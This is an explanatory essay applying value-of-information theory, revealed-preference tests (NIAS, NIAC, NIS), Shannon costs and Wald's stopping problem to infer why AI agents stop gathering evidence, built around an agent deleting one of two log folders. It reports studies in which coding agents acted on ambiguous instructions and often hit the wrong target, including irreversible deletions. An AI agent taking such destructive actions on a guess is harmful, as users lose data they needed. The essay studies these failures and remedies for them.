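# Inferring AI agents' implicit information costs from when they stop gathering evidence

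## What it can mean when an agent stops asking and acts

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Before most of these actions, it could gather more evidence by asking the user, looking something up or checking its own work. An agent stops early when it acts or answers even though more evidence was available and worth the actual cost of getting it. Economists have methods for inferring information costs from people's choices. Researchers can try the same methods on agents, but what the result means depends on why the agent stopped.

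Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old logs" on a server, and the agent finds two folders that fit. It is 80% confident that one of them is the right folder, and it deletes that one without asking. Four times in five it deletes the right folder and nobody notices, but one time in five the user loses files that somebody needed.

Agents often act on unclear instructions instead of asking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine server and repository jobs. When the instruction identified the target only by phrases such as "the old one", the agents still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the set-up. When they acted, they hit a wrong target three-quarters of the time. Newer models also ask little. On the information tasks of *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where users most often left a requirement unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a question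 in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and every other model in 5% or fewer.

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the *state* is the relevant fact that the agent does not know, here which of the two folders the user meant. The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each possible state, here 0.8 and 0.2. The *payoff* measures how good the result is, say 1 for deleting the right folder and 0 for deleting the wrong one. The *stakes* are the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong final action, here also 1.

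Acting at once yields 0.8 on average. If the agent asks and the user's reply identifies the right folder, the agent deletes it and gets 1 − c, where c is the cost of asking. Asking is better when 1 − c is more than 0.8, so when c is below 0.2.

That 0.2 is the *value of information*, the expected gain in payoff from deciding after receiving a piece of information instead of before. All of it comes from the one case in five in which the reply changes what the agent does. In the other four, the user confirms the folder that the agent would have deleted anyway, so the agent incurs c without any gain from asking.

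Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out the general rule for agents that talk to users. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best action under belief b. A question q may bring different answers y, each with a probability p(y), and each answer would leave the agent with a new belief b_y. Then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from this figure, asks the question with the highest positive remainder, and repeats the calculation using the reply. It acts once no question has a positive remainder.

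Information can also be valuable because it lets an agent give up a cautious choice when a riskier one is better. In an example from *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a stock yields 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and −4 in a bad one, while a bond always yields 1. An uninformed buyer takes the bond, since the stock yields only 2/3 on average. A buyer who will learn the state first can take the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected yield of (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. An agent that would leave both log folders alone without further information is in the same position as the uninformed buyer.

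When the stakes are higher, an agent should be more confident before it acts. If a right deletion is worth s more than a wrong one, and the agent is sure of its folder to degree p, a decisive reply is worth (1 − p) × s. The agent should therefore ask while p is below 1 − c/s, where c is the cost of asking, and act once p reaches that level. The level of confidence at which an agent stops gathering evidence and acts is its *stopping threshold*. With a cost of 0.05, the right threshold is 95% at stakes of 1 and 99.5% at stakes of 10. Dong and colleagues use these same two payoffs in their tests, 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. They object to confidence thresholds that developers set by hand because each task and each cost needs a new one, as the formula's dependence on s and c shows.

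If questions were free, an agent that cared about its payoff would have almost no reason to skip one. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had it in an unpublished note. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected payoff of an informed decision is never lower than that of an uninformed one, and is strictly higher if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Asking lets the agent pick the best action for each answer the user might give, rather than a single action for all of them, and the agent can still take the action it first had in mind.

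The proof holds only if the agent expects to learn properly from the answer and then to choose well, and if finding out leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with a film scene in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

Bayesians have tended to explain away apparent exceptions to Good's result by supposing "a hidden cost to learning", as Wheeler puts it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Wheeler thinks they do this too quickly. In some games, for instance, a player does worse once the opponent knows that she has the information, even if the information was free. An agent with two log folders is unlikely to be in such a game, but Wheeler's objection still applies. When an agent skips a question, some condition of the theorem has failed, but it may not be the condition that information is free.

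### One deletion, several explanations

So far the example has stipulated the belief and the cost, but an engineer who reads the record of the run afterwards knows neither. The record contains an instruction, two folders and a deletion. Even if the engineer has good grounds for saying that the folders' names and dates support a probability of 0.8, the deletion still has at least four possible explanations.

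| What lies behind the deletion | Agent's confidence in its folder | Chance it gives the reply of being right | Cost it puts on asking | Expected payoff of acting | Expected payoff of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking seems expensive | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The agent is overconfident | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The agent distrusts the reply | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
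| The agent compared nothing | any | any | none | not computed | not computed |

If the agent's belief is 0.8 and the reply is fully reliable, any cost of 0.2 or more explains the deletion. If the cost is only 0.05, the belief must be at least 0.95 to explain it. If the belief is 0.8 but the user names the right folder only with probability r, an agent that follows the reply succeeds with probability r, so it gains r − 0.8 over acting at once. At a cost of 0.05, the agent will ask only if r is at least 0.85. If r is below 0.8, the reply is useless even at zero cost, because the agent has more reason to trust its own guess than an answer that contradicts it.

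A combination of these explanations can also fit the same behavior. An agent that is 88% sure, expects the reply to be right 95% of the time and treats the question as costing 0.08 will also delete without asking, and none of those numbers looks odd on its own. The agent may also regard a wrong deletion as a minor nuisance. If it puts the stakes at 0.2 instead of 1, a perfect reply is worth only 0.04 to it, so it won't ask if asking costs 0.05. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) describes the same problem in economics generally, where observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. He advises measuring expectations separately, as probabilities, instead of assuming them as economists usually had.

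These stories have three possible explanations. The agent may have an *implicit information cost*, meaning that it behaves as if each question, search or check carried a penalty, although the task states none. Such an agent could still judge correctly how uncertain its guess is and how much a reply would help.

An agent may also stop asking because it puts a *low expected value* on more information. It may be overconfident, distrust the answer it would get, or underestimate the harm a mistake would do. Such an agent might correctly estimate the cost of asking and still stop too soon, as may happen with search agents that answer after reading too little.

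The remaining possibility is that the agent doesn't weigh costs against benefits at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, with little guidance on when to ask them. A model trained this way might go straight from instruction to command without comparing anything. It might also follow a crude rule, such as acting whenever it is more than 75% sure. In a single case, that rule is indistinguishable from a cost of asking. But the implied cost rises from 0.25 at stakes of 1 to 2.5 at stakes of 10, so no fixed cost per question describes the rule.

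The difference matters for fixing the agent. If asking carries an implicit cost, it makes sense to lower that cost. Ji and colleagues recommend, among other things, that the software around the model include an explicit tool for asking the user questions, so that asking takes little effort.

If a developer tries the same remedy on an overconfident agent, the agent will ask more questions, many of them where it shouldn't. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, and the real cost of a question is 0.05. The developer has to add a reward of more than 0.04 per question before the agent asks in these cases. But the same reward also makes it ask in cases where it is 97% confident and right 97% of the time, and there a question costs 0.05 for a gain of 0.03. Better calibration, meaning confidence that matches how often the agent is right, would make it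 ask in the first set of cases without adding questions in the second.

Neither remedy would help much with an agent that doesn't make the comparison at all. Its developer would have to add the comparison, for example by making the model estimate the value of each question before it acts, as Dong and colleagues' method does. A blunter option, which works whatever the cause, is Ji and colleagues' suggestion that the operating system intercept destructive commands and hold them until someone outside confirms. This would protect the log folders, but it wouldn't help with an ambiguous email or a hasty answer, where there is no dangerous command to intercept.

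### The real price of asking

Whether the deletion was a mistake depends on the actual cost of asking. Dong and colleagues define that cost as the user's time and effort, but delay should count too. If the user is asleep and the server's disk will be full within the hour, the cost may well be above 0.2, in which case the agent is right to guess. If the user is at the keyboard and can answer in one word, the cost is probably below 0.05, which would mean the agent stopped gathering evidence too early.

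An implicit cost is not automatically a defect. Few instructions specify how much a minute of the user's attention is worth, and an agent that acts on roughly the right value is behaving as a considerate assistant would. The implicit cost is a fault only if it is far too high, or so low that the agent pesters people.

Questions also lose value as they multiply. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may be deserved. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a report of a user who repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. If a user says yes to everything, asking "Shall I delete this folder?" has a value of information of zero, and an agent is right to expect no help from the reply.

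The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that an answer cannot rescue work that already depends on a wrong assumption. They therefore say that an answer can be worth no more than its value at the start multiplied by the share of the agent's actions not yet committed to such an assumption. That share may shrink gradually on a long job, but with the log folders it drops from 100% to zero in one command.

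### Revealed preference

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what an agent values from its choices, after testing whether any stable valuation fits them. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014) treats the classic setting as a machine learning problem. An observer sees prices, a budget and what a shopper bought, and looks for a utility function (a numerical score for every possible basket) under which the shopper bought the best basket the budget allowed. For an AI agent, the choice is whether to ask a question, and a single decision, such as one deletion, is too little evidence. Suppose the agent's belief stays at 0.8, it trusts the reply fully, and only the stakes change. If it skips the question at stakes of 1 and asks at stakes of 2, its implicit cost lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If it asks at stakes of 1 and skips at stakes of 10, the cost would have to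 be at most 0.2 and also at least 2, so no fixed cost fits. The method requires a stable cost because one that could change with every choice would fit any record. For choices that depend on costly attention, economists have stated this requirement as two exact conditions, No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) and No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC).

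## The revealed-preference test for costly attention

Both conditions come from a theorem that Caplin and Dean proved in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014). It concerns people who choose how much to learn before they act. Economists call such people *rationally inattentive* if they ignore information only when it isn't worth its cost. The theorem assumes very little about that cost, which may rise smoothly with the amount learned, be fixed, or be infinite for information that can't be obtained. The test checks whether some cost would make the observed choices the best ones available.

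### The data

Suppose an engineer turns the log-folder case into an experiment. Each run has two folders, A and B. A coin flip decides which one the user wants deleted, and the instruction fits both equally well. The agent can read timestamps, open files or write to the user before it deletes a folder. In one batch of runs, the agent gets a reward of 1 for deleting the right folder and 0 for deleting the wrong one. In another batch, the reward for deleting the right folder is 10.

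In Caplin and Dean's terms, each batch is a *decision problem*, which consists of a set of available actions and a payoff u(a, ω) for each action a in each state ω. The prior μ(ω) is the probability of state ω before the agent has looked at anything, here one half. For each problem, the engineer records P(a|ω), the share of runs with true state ω in which the agent took action a. These shares are called *state-dependent choice data*. The engineer needs the true states because a list of deletions alone would show folder A deleted half the time whether the agent was careful or guessing.

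The engineer doesn't need to watch the agent gather evidence, because Bayes' rule recovers much of what it learned. The probability of state ω, given that the agent took action a, is

γᵃ(ω) = μ(ω)P(a|ω) / Σ_ν μ(ν)P(a|ν).

Caplin and Dean call this the *revealed posterior*. If the agent deletes A in 70% of the runs where A is the right folder and in 30% of the other runs, then A is the right folder in 70% of the runs where the agent deletes it. The revealed posteriors and their frequencies make up the *revealed information structure*.

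The revealed structure is a cautious estimate of what the agent knew, because it may contain less information than the agent had but never more. Suppose the agent deletes A sometimes when it is 60% sure and equally often when it is 80% sure. The data show only the average, 70%. Statisticians call the revealed structure a *garbling* of the true one, and David Blackwell proved that in any decision problem, an agent can't do better on average with garbled information than with the original.

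### The two conditions

NIAS, which Caplin had introduced with Daniel Martin, applies to each problem separately. Given what the agent evidently learned, no other final action would have paid better. In symbols, for every action a that the agent takes and every available alternative b,

Σ_ω γᵃ(ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω γᵃ(ω) u(b, ω).

If A was the right folder in only 40% of the runs where the agent deleted A, the agent would have done better to delete B in all of those runs. The cost of information can't explain this mistake, because the agent already had the information that favored B. But NIAS doesn't require an agent to learn anything. If A and B are equally likely to be the right folder, an agent that reads nothing and deletes A every time satisfies NIAS, because it has no reason to prefer B.

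NIAC compares problems with each other. Let G(D, π) be the expected payoff in problem D from information structure π, if the agent takes the best action after everything it learns and before anyone subtracts a cost:

G(D, π) = Σ_γ π(γ) max_a Σ_ω γ(ω) u(a, ω),

where π(γ) is how often the agent ends up with belief γ. Now take any ring of problems D₁, …, D_J and hand each problem the information that the agent used in the next one, with the last problem taking over the information from the first. NIAC requires that this reshuffling not raise the total payoff:

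Σ_j G(D_j, π_j) ≥ Σ_j G(D_j, π_{j+1}), where π_{J+1} = π₁.

With two problems, the reshuffling is a swap. The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical agents in the folder experiment.

| Accuracy when a right deletion pays 1 | Accuracy when it pays 10 | Total payoff as observed | Total payoff after the swap | NIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.7 + 9.0 = 9.7 | 0.9 + 7.0 = 7.9 | holds |
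| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.8 + 7.5 = 8.3 | 0.75 + 8.0 = 8.75 | fails |

The agent in the upper row used its best information on the high-stakes problem. The agent in the lower row did the reverse, and it would have earned more by switching which problem it examined more carefully. When the rewards for the two states are equal, as here, NIAC requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises.

### Why the conditions are necessary and sufficient

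Caplin and Dean prove that state-dependent choice data fit some cost of information if and only if they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC. The data fit if some function K assigns a cost to each information structure π so that, in every problem D, the agent's information structure maximises G(D, π) − K(π) and its actions are the best ones given that information.

It is easy to see why NIAS is necessary, since an agent that passes over a better action is not maximising anything. For NIAC, take the agent in the upper row and write K(0.7) and K(0.9) for the costs of its two information structures. If its choices were optimal, then at reward 1

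0.7 − K(0.7) ≥ 0.9 − K(0.9),

and at reward 10

9 − K(0.9) ≥ 7 − K(0.7).

Adding the two lines cancels the costs, because each appears once on each side, and leaves 9.7 ≥ 7.9, which is NIAC. The costs cancel in the same way around a ring of any length. For the agent in the lower row, the two lines contradict each other. It acquired the 80% information when the reward was 1, so that information can cost at most 0.05 more than the 75% information. It passed up the 80% information when the reward was 10, so the difference must also be at least 0.5.

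The engineer has to use the revealed information structure instead of the true one, but this cannot make the test reject an agent that chooses its information optimally given its information costs. In the problem it was inferred from, the revealed structure yields exactly the payoff the agent received. In any other problem, by Blackwell's theorem, it yields at most what the true structure would have. So if swapping revealed structures between problems raises the total payoff, swapping the true structures would have raised it by at least as much.

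Surprisingly, these two conditions are also sufficient. In the proof in their online appendix, Caplin and Dean treat the data as a matching between decision problems and information structures. Any rearrangement of the pairs splits into separate cycles. If no cycle raises the total payoff, no rearrangement does, so the observed matching is optimal. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that an optimal matching of this kind always has a set of prices at which neither side gains by switching partners. Caplin and Dean interpret those prices as the costs of information, and set the cost of every structure the agent never used to infinity. NIAS then guarantees that the agent's actions were optimal given its information.

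The choices of the agent in the upper row are consistent with a cost of 0 for the 70% information and 1 for the 90% information. At reward 1, the agent nets 0.7 with the 70% information and would net −0.1 with the 90% information. At reward 10, it nets 8 with the 90% information and would net 7 with the 70% information.

The analysis so far treats learning as one decision, but agents usually learn in steps, such as reading a file, thinking again and perhaps asking a question. Caplin and Dean extend the theorem to people who decide after each step whether to continue. The same two conditions remain necessary and sufficient, even though the observer sees neither the steps nor how long they took. The point at which an agent stops is also evidence about the cost, but this test doesn't use it.

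### Ranges instead of numbers

For the agent in the upper row, the better information costs between 0.2 and 2 more than the poorer information. The lower limit is the gain the agent passed up at reward 1, and the upper limit is the gain it chose to pursue at reward 10. Every value in between fits the data equally well.

More batches would narrow the range. Suppose the engineer adds one in which a correct deletion is worth 3. The extra cost is at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the agent again reaches 90% accuracy, and at least 0.6 if it stays at 70%. Caplin and Dean point out that if the agent uses only a limited number of information structures, enough well-chosen problems can make the bounds arbitrarily tight.

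So far, these bounds apply only to the difference between two costs. To bound a single cost, the engineer has to assume that learning nothing is free. The 70% information then costs at most 0.2, because that is how much it raised the expected reward over a coin flip when the reward was 1. The 90% information costs at most 2 more, so its total cost is at most 2.2. Comparing the 90% information directly with guessing at reward 10 gives a looser limit of 4.

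Information that the agent never acquires has only a lower limit. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) give a formula that extends costs c_k for the structures π_k in the data to every other structure:

C(π) = max_k { c_k + G(D_k, π) − G(D_k, π_k) }.

If guessing is free, the 70% information costs 0.2 and the 90% information costs 1.2, then accuracy p costs at least the larger of p − 0.5 and 10p − 7.8. Certainty about the folder therefore costs at least 2.2, but the agent would have behaved the same way if it cost 5 or 500. This limitation applies directly when an agent stops early. If asking the user would have settled the matter and the agent never asks, its choices can reveal a lower bound on the cost it assigns to asking, but not the cost itself.

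Caplin and Dean prove that whenever choices fit some cost function, they also fit one in which learning nothing has zero cost, more information never lowers the cost, and the agent can randomise between two ways of learning at their average cost. An engineer may assume these properties for convenience, but can't confirm them from the choices.

### What the test takes for granted

The basic version of the theorem assumes that the observer knows the payoffs and the prior. In a laboratory the experimenter sets both, though a subject or an agent may act on different ones. Caplin and Dean show that the test can still rule out some behavior when the observer knows neither. Suppose a chooser is offered two bets on an unknown state, each winning a prize in one state and nothing in the other, and always takes the same bet without gathering any information about the state. The experimenter then adds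 an option that wins the prize in both states, and the chooser now works out the state perfectly and takes the winning bet. The chooser learned the state only when that information was no longer needed to win. No prior that leaves both states possible can explain this pattern, whether the chooser prefers winning or losing.

The cost must also stay the same across problems, in the same units as the payoff. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy study a looser version in which each problem k has its own weight λ_k on payoffs relative to costs. NIAC is the special case with equal weights. If the weights can differ, even the agent in the lower row of the table passes, as long as it gives each unit of payoff at least ten times as much weight in the low-stakes problem. An agent that treated rewards of 1 and 10 as nearly equal would come close to this. So an agent that fails NIAC may not be weighing costs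 against payoffs at all, or it may be weighing costs against stakes other than the ones the engineer set.

Passing the test is also ambiguous, because an agent that underestimates the value of information can make the same choices as one with a high implicit cost. The theorem assumes that the agent correctly judges how much information would improve its choice. Suppose instead that the agent acts as if every such gain were half its true size. It will then gather information whenever the gain exceeds twice the cost. Its choices still satisfy NIAS and NIAC, but the engineer's calculations yield a range for a cost twice as large as the one the agent actually places on asking.

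### Fixed capacity

An agent may also learn little because it cannot learn more. In a *fixed-capacity* model, some information is out of reach and everything within reach is free. The agent picks whatever feasible information suits the problem at hand, and never has a reason to economise. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, show that choices fit such a model if and only if they pass a stricter test, No Improving Switches (NIS). For every pair of problems i and j, the payoff that the agent actually earned in problem i must be at least

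G(D_i, π_j),

the payoff it could have had there with the information it used in problem j. Setting i = j gives back NIAS.

NIAC allows a swap to improve one problem as long as it harms the others by more, since the agent may have passed up the better information because of a difference in cost. NIS allows no improvement in any problem, because an agent has no reason to pass up better information when it is free. In the folder experiment, NIS therefore requires accuracy to be the same at both rewards. The agent with 70% and 90% accuracy fails, since it could have used its better information at reward 1 and earned 0.9 instead of 0.7.

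An agent that is right 75% of the time at both rewards passes NIS, and therefore NIAC as well. But an agent with a crude rule, such as stopping at 75% confidence whatever the stakes, could produce the same record. This record is consistent with Caplin and Dean's theorem because the cost of anything beyond 75% accuracy can be as high as necessary. The engineer can learn somewhat more by making sure that the user could have given the agent a decisive answer. Fixed capacity then can't explain the agent's behavior, and an implicit cost would have to be at least 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to explain why the agent didn't ask at reward 10. The engineer can judge whether 2.5 is a plausible cost for one question.

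### Experiments with people

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran the test on students in New York. A screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the number of red balls was the state. The students knew the probability of each state beforehand and chose an action that paid off in some states and not in others. There was no time limit and no charge for looking. Anyone willing to count the balls could have been right almost every time, so mistakes reflected reluctance to spend time and effort counting.

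One of the four experiments has the same form as the folder example. Fifty-two students judged whether a screen had 49 or 51 red balls, which were equally likely. Each student did this 50 times at each of four reward levels. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a one-percent chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh paid in chances because expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning a prize, but not necessarily to dollars.

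Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and the combined data satisfied both conditions. Of the students, 81% showed no statistically significant violation of either condition, 17% violated NIAC and 2% violated NIAS. The 81% figure is somewhat generous, because students passed unless a violation was statistically significant, and Dean and Neligh admit that the setting is undemanding. Some students were close to guessing at every reward, some were nearly perfect even for 5 points, and others became accurate only when the reward was large.

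In another experiment, students' attention changed in a way that fixed information cannot explain. Each student faced two problems, in random order. One offered a choice between a sure 50 points and a bet that paid less than 50 in one state and slightly more than 50 in the other. Students had little to gain from studying the screen, and they mostly took the sure option. The other problem added a third option, worth 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. This made studying the screen worthwhile, and students who found that they were in the second state had good reason to take the original bet. In that state, students took the original bet 56% of the time, compared with 28% in the problem without the third option. If their information had stayed the same, adding an option could not have made them choose the original bet more often.

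People also attend more to the distinctions that earn them more money. In an earlier experiment, Caplin and Dean used four equally likely states, with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. The first two are hard to tell apart, and so are the last two. In one problem, a right answer paid $10 for one of these pairs and $1 for the other, and a second problem reversed the rewards. Students were right 73% of the time in the states that paid $10 and 65% of the time in those that paid $1. NIAC requires this pattern. An agent would show something equivalent if it asked about a detail that could ruin the job but not about a trivial one.

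These results are evidence against fixed capacity, at least for counting balls. Caplin and colleagues reanalysed the data from the four-reward experiment. The students averaged 3.34 points in the 5-point problem, but would have averaged 3.55 with the information they used in the 40-point problem, so they fail NIS. If they had used their information from the 5-point problem in the 40-point problem, they would have lost 1.6 points, far more than the 0.21 gained from the first switch, so they pass NIAC.

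The answer depends on the task. In a 2020 experiment by Ambuj Dewan and Nathaniel Neligh, people had to say how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42, or how wide an angle was, from 35 to 55 degrees. Caplin and colleagues divided the trials into quarters by reward. In the dot task, using the information from the highest-reward quarter would have raised people's average payoff in the lowest-reward quarter from 6.18 to 9.25 points. In the angle task, it would have lowered the payoff slightly, from 5.84 to 5.74, and the data gave no significant evidence against fixed capacity. People can recount dots, but staring longer at an angle doesn't help much. An agent might stop early in either kind of task. Another search can turn up a missing fact, but rereading an ambiguous instruction may not help.

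### The Shannon cost

Many economic models go beyond the general theorem and assume a particular cost of information, based on Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* of a belief γ is

H(γ) = −Σ_ω γ(ω) ln γ(ω).

It is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states seem equally likely. The cost of an information structure is proportional to the average fall in entropy that it brings, which is called *mutual information*:

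K(π) = κ [H(μ) − Σ_γ π(γ) H(γ)].

The only unknown is κ, the cost per unit of information. With two equally likely folders, entropy starts at 0.693. It falls to 0.611 if the agent becomes 70% sure of one folder and to 0.325 if it becomes 90% sure. The cost is κ times the drop in entropy, so reaching 70% costs 0.082κ and reaching 90% costs 0.368κ.

With a single unknown, the model makes very sharp predictions. When there are two equally likely states and a reward x for matching the right one, an agent with this cost reaches the accuracy p at which

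ln(p / (1 − p)) = x / κ.

Under the Shannon cost, accuracy of 70% at reward 1 implies that κ is about 1.2, which in turn implies accuracy of 99.98% at reward 10. An agent that reached only 90% at reward 10 would still satisfy NIAS and NIAC, so some cost of information fits its behaviour, but the Shannon cost does not.

Dean and Neligh's students departed from the model in the same direction. By the formula, their 67% accuracy at 5 points implies a κ of about 7, and with that κ they should have been almost always right at 95 points. They were right 75% of the time, which implies a κ of about 86. Averaging over people with different costs could distort this calculation, so Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of rewards for each student separately. In 66 of the 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

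Another flaw of the Shannon cost is that it ignores how alike two states look. In an experiment with 23 students, the number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 values around 50, and the payoff depended only on which side of the middle the number fell. The model implies the same accuracy for 51 red balls as for 60, but the students' accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from the middle.

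The evidence on changing priors was mixed. Dean and Neligh raised the probability of one state from 50% to as much as 85%. According to the model, students whose confidence after looking at the 50–50 screens had been below this new probability should now have stopped looking and always picked the likelier state. Only about 30% of them did, though this was a larger share than among the students who had been more confident. The models that best fit all the data had been modified to allow a more flexible response to rewards and to make similar states harder to tell apart.

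So the evidence that people respond to incentives as if information were costly is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cost formula. An engineer who fitted a Shannon cost to an agent's behaviour on low-stakes tasks would predict almost perfect checking on high-stakes ones. If the agent resembled these students, it would check much less reliably than predicted on the tasks where mistakes do more harm.

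### Costs inferred from choices among menus

de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, look at an earlier moment, before any information arrives. In their set-up a person chooses today among *menus*, meaning sets of options, and will pick an option from the chosen menu tomorrow, after gathering as much information as seems worthwhile. How much a menu is worth today depends on how much learning it will require. People who find information expensive will pay less for a menu that is only good if they study it.

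Let V(F) be the value of menu F, measured by the sure payment that the person would accept in its place. If the person chooses information optimally, then

V(F) = max_π [G(F, π) − c(π)],

where c is the hidden cost. Suppose an agent that faces the folder task at reward 10 would give it up for a sure payment of 8, but not for less. Information with 90% accuracy would bring in 9 before costs, so it must cost the agent at least 1. If it cost less, the task would be worth more than 8. Each menu yields a lower limit of this kind, and the true cost is the highest of them:

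c(π) = sup_F [G(F, π) − V(F)].

De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the formula gives the only cost function that fits the agent's preferences, as long as learning nothing is free, more information never costs less, and a mixture of two information structures never costs more than the average of the two. Caplin and Dean's data are also compatible with these three properties, but because the data are finite, they allow a range of costs. Another advantage of the menu method is that the observer never needs to learn the true state.

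The method includes tests of whether a cost exists. An extra option should never make a menu worse, because the agent can ignore it. A more distinctive sign is a dislike of planning for two things at once. Suppose the agent expects 9 from the folder task and values it at 8 after subtracting an information cost of 1. Now a coin flip will decide whether the task counts or the agent receives 8 instead, and the coin lands only after the agent has finished looking. If the agent looks as carefully as before, it expects 4.5 + 4 − 1 = 7.5, because it bears the full cost of information that it will need only half the time. An agent with fixed capacity has no cost of looking, so it would still value the arrangement at 8. De Oliveira and colleagues show that indifference to such coin flips is exactly what distinguishes fixed capacity from costly information.

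To recover the full cost function, an observer would need the agent's valuation of every possible menu. A finite list of menus again gives only lower limits. The valuations are also forecasts, so an agent that expects too little from its own research will accept a smaller sure payment in place of the folder task, and the formula will yield a higher cost of information because of this pessimism.

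## Estimating the cost of evidence from the moment of stopping

Caplin and Dean's test compares final actions and leaves out how much evidence the agent gathered before each one. For AI agents, a record of this evidence usually exists, because the software around the model can log every search, file read and message. An engineer who also knows how informative each step was can use the point where the agent stopped to estimate a range for the agent's implicit cost of one more step.

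### Wald's problem

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the classic treatment of deciding when to stop gathering evidence. In his model, a decision-maker has to name which of two possible states is true, and after each observation either chooses or pays for another observation. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to systems that put a two-answer question to several language models, such as whether a code patch is ready to run. Such a system updates its belief after every answer and stops once its probability of error falls below a set limit. When single answers carry little information, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance costs four times as much as the best plan that decides after each answer whether to continue.

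Li and colleagues start from the error limit and look for the lowest-cost way to meet it. An engineer studying an early stop works in reverse, starting from when the agent stopped and inferring what cost of evidence would have made that the right moment.

In the folder example, let b be the agent's belief that folder A is the right one, c the cost of a query, and 1 the payoff for a correct deletion. The best expected payoff from this point on is

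V(b) = max { b, 1 − b, E[V(b′)] − c },

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. The three entries are the payoffs from deleting A now, deleting B now and looking further.

The best policy is a stopping threshold. Any complete plan earns one amount if A is right and another if B is right, so its expected payoff is a straight line in b. V(b) is the highest of these lines at each belief, so it is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Suppose that deleting A at once is optimal at a belief of 0.9. It is also optimal at a belief of 1, where nothing is left to learn, so V(b) = b at both points. Between them, V(b) can't rise above the line b because it is convex, and it can't fall below the line because the agent can always delete A at once. Deleting A is therefore optimal at every belief from 0.9 to 1. The same argument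 applies to B at the other end, and between the two thresholds the agent should keep looking.

The thresholds stay constant as evidence comes in, because every query has the same cost and the agent can't recover the cost of past queries. They would change if the number of queries were capped or if each query cost more than the last.

### From a stopping point to a cost

Suppose the user is unreachable and the two folders are equally likely. The agent can read files, and each file gives an independent clue that points to the right folder with probability 0.7. Since all clues are equally strong, only the lead matters, meaning the number of clues for one folder minus the number for the other. At a lead of k, the favored folder is the right one with probability

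p_k = 0.7^k / (0.7^k + 0.3^k).

Each clue moves the count toward the true folder by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the agent stops, the count favors the true folder by k with probability p_k and the wrong one by k otherwise, so the true folder's average lead is k(2p_k − 1). Dividing this by 0.4 gives the average number of queries needed to reach a lead of k.

| Lead at which the agent stops | Accuracy | Average number of queries | Cost per query that makes this the best policy |
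|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guesses at once) | 0.500 | 0 | above 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.059 to 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 0.028 to 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 0.014 to 0.028 |

The last column comes from comparing neighboring rows. Waiting for a lead of 1 instead of guessing raises accuracy by 0.2 and takes one query, so an agent that does this puts the cost of a query at 0.2 or less. Waiting for a lead of 2 would raise accuracy by another 0.145 and take 2.45 more queries on average, or 0.059 per query. An agent that stops at a lead of 1 must therefore put the cost at 0.059 or more.

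If reading a file really costs 0.02, the agent should wait for a lead of 3. If it stops at a lead of 1 instead, it behaves as if each file had an implicit information cost of between 0.039 and 0.18 on top of the real cost. The range is wide because each clue changes the agent's confidence by a large amount. Weaker clues would let the agent stop at more finely spaced levels of confidence, so the engineer could narrow the range.

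The engineer also needs more than one run. An agent that waits for a lead of 2 stops after two queries in 58% of runs and after four or more in the rest, so a single short log provides little information about the threshold.

### Other reasons to stop at a lead of 1

The table assumes that the agent knows how reliable the clues are and looks as far ahead as necessary. If either assumption is false, the inferred cost can be badly wrong.

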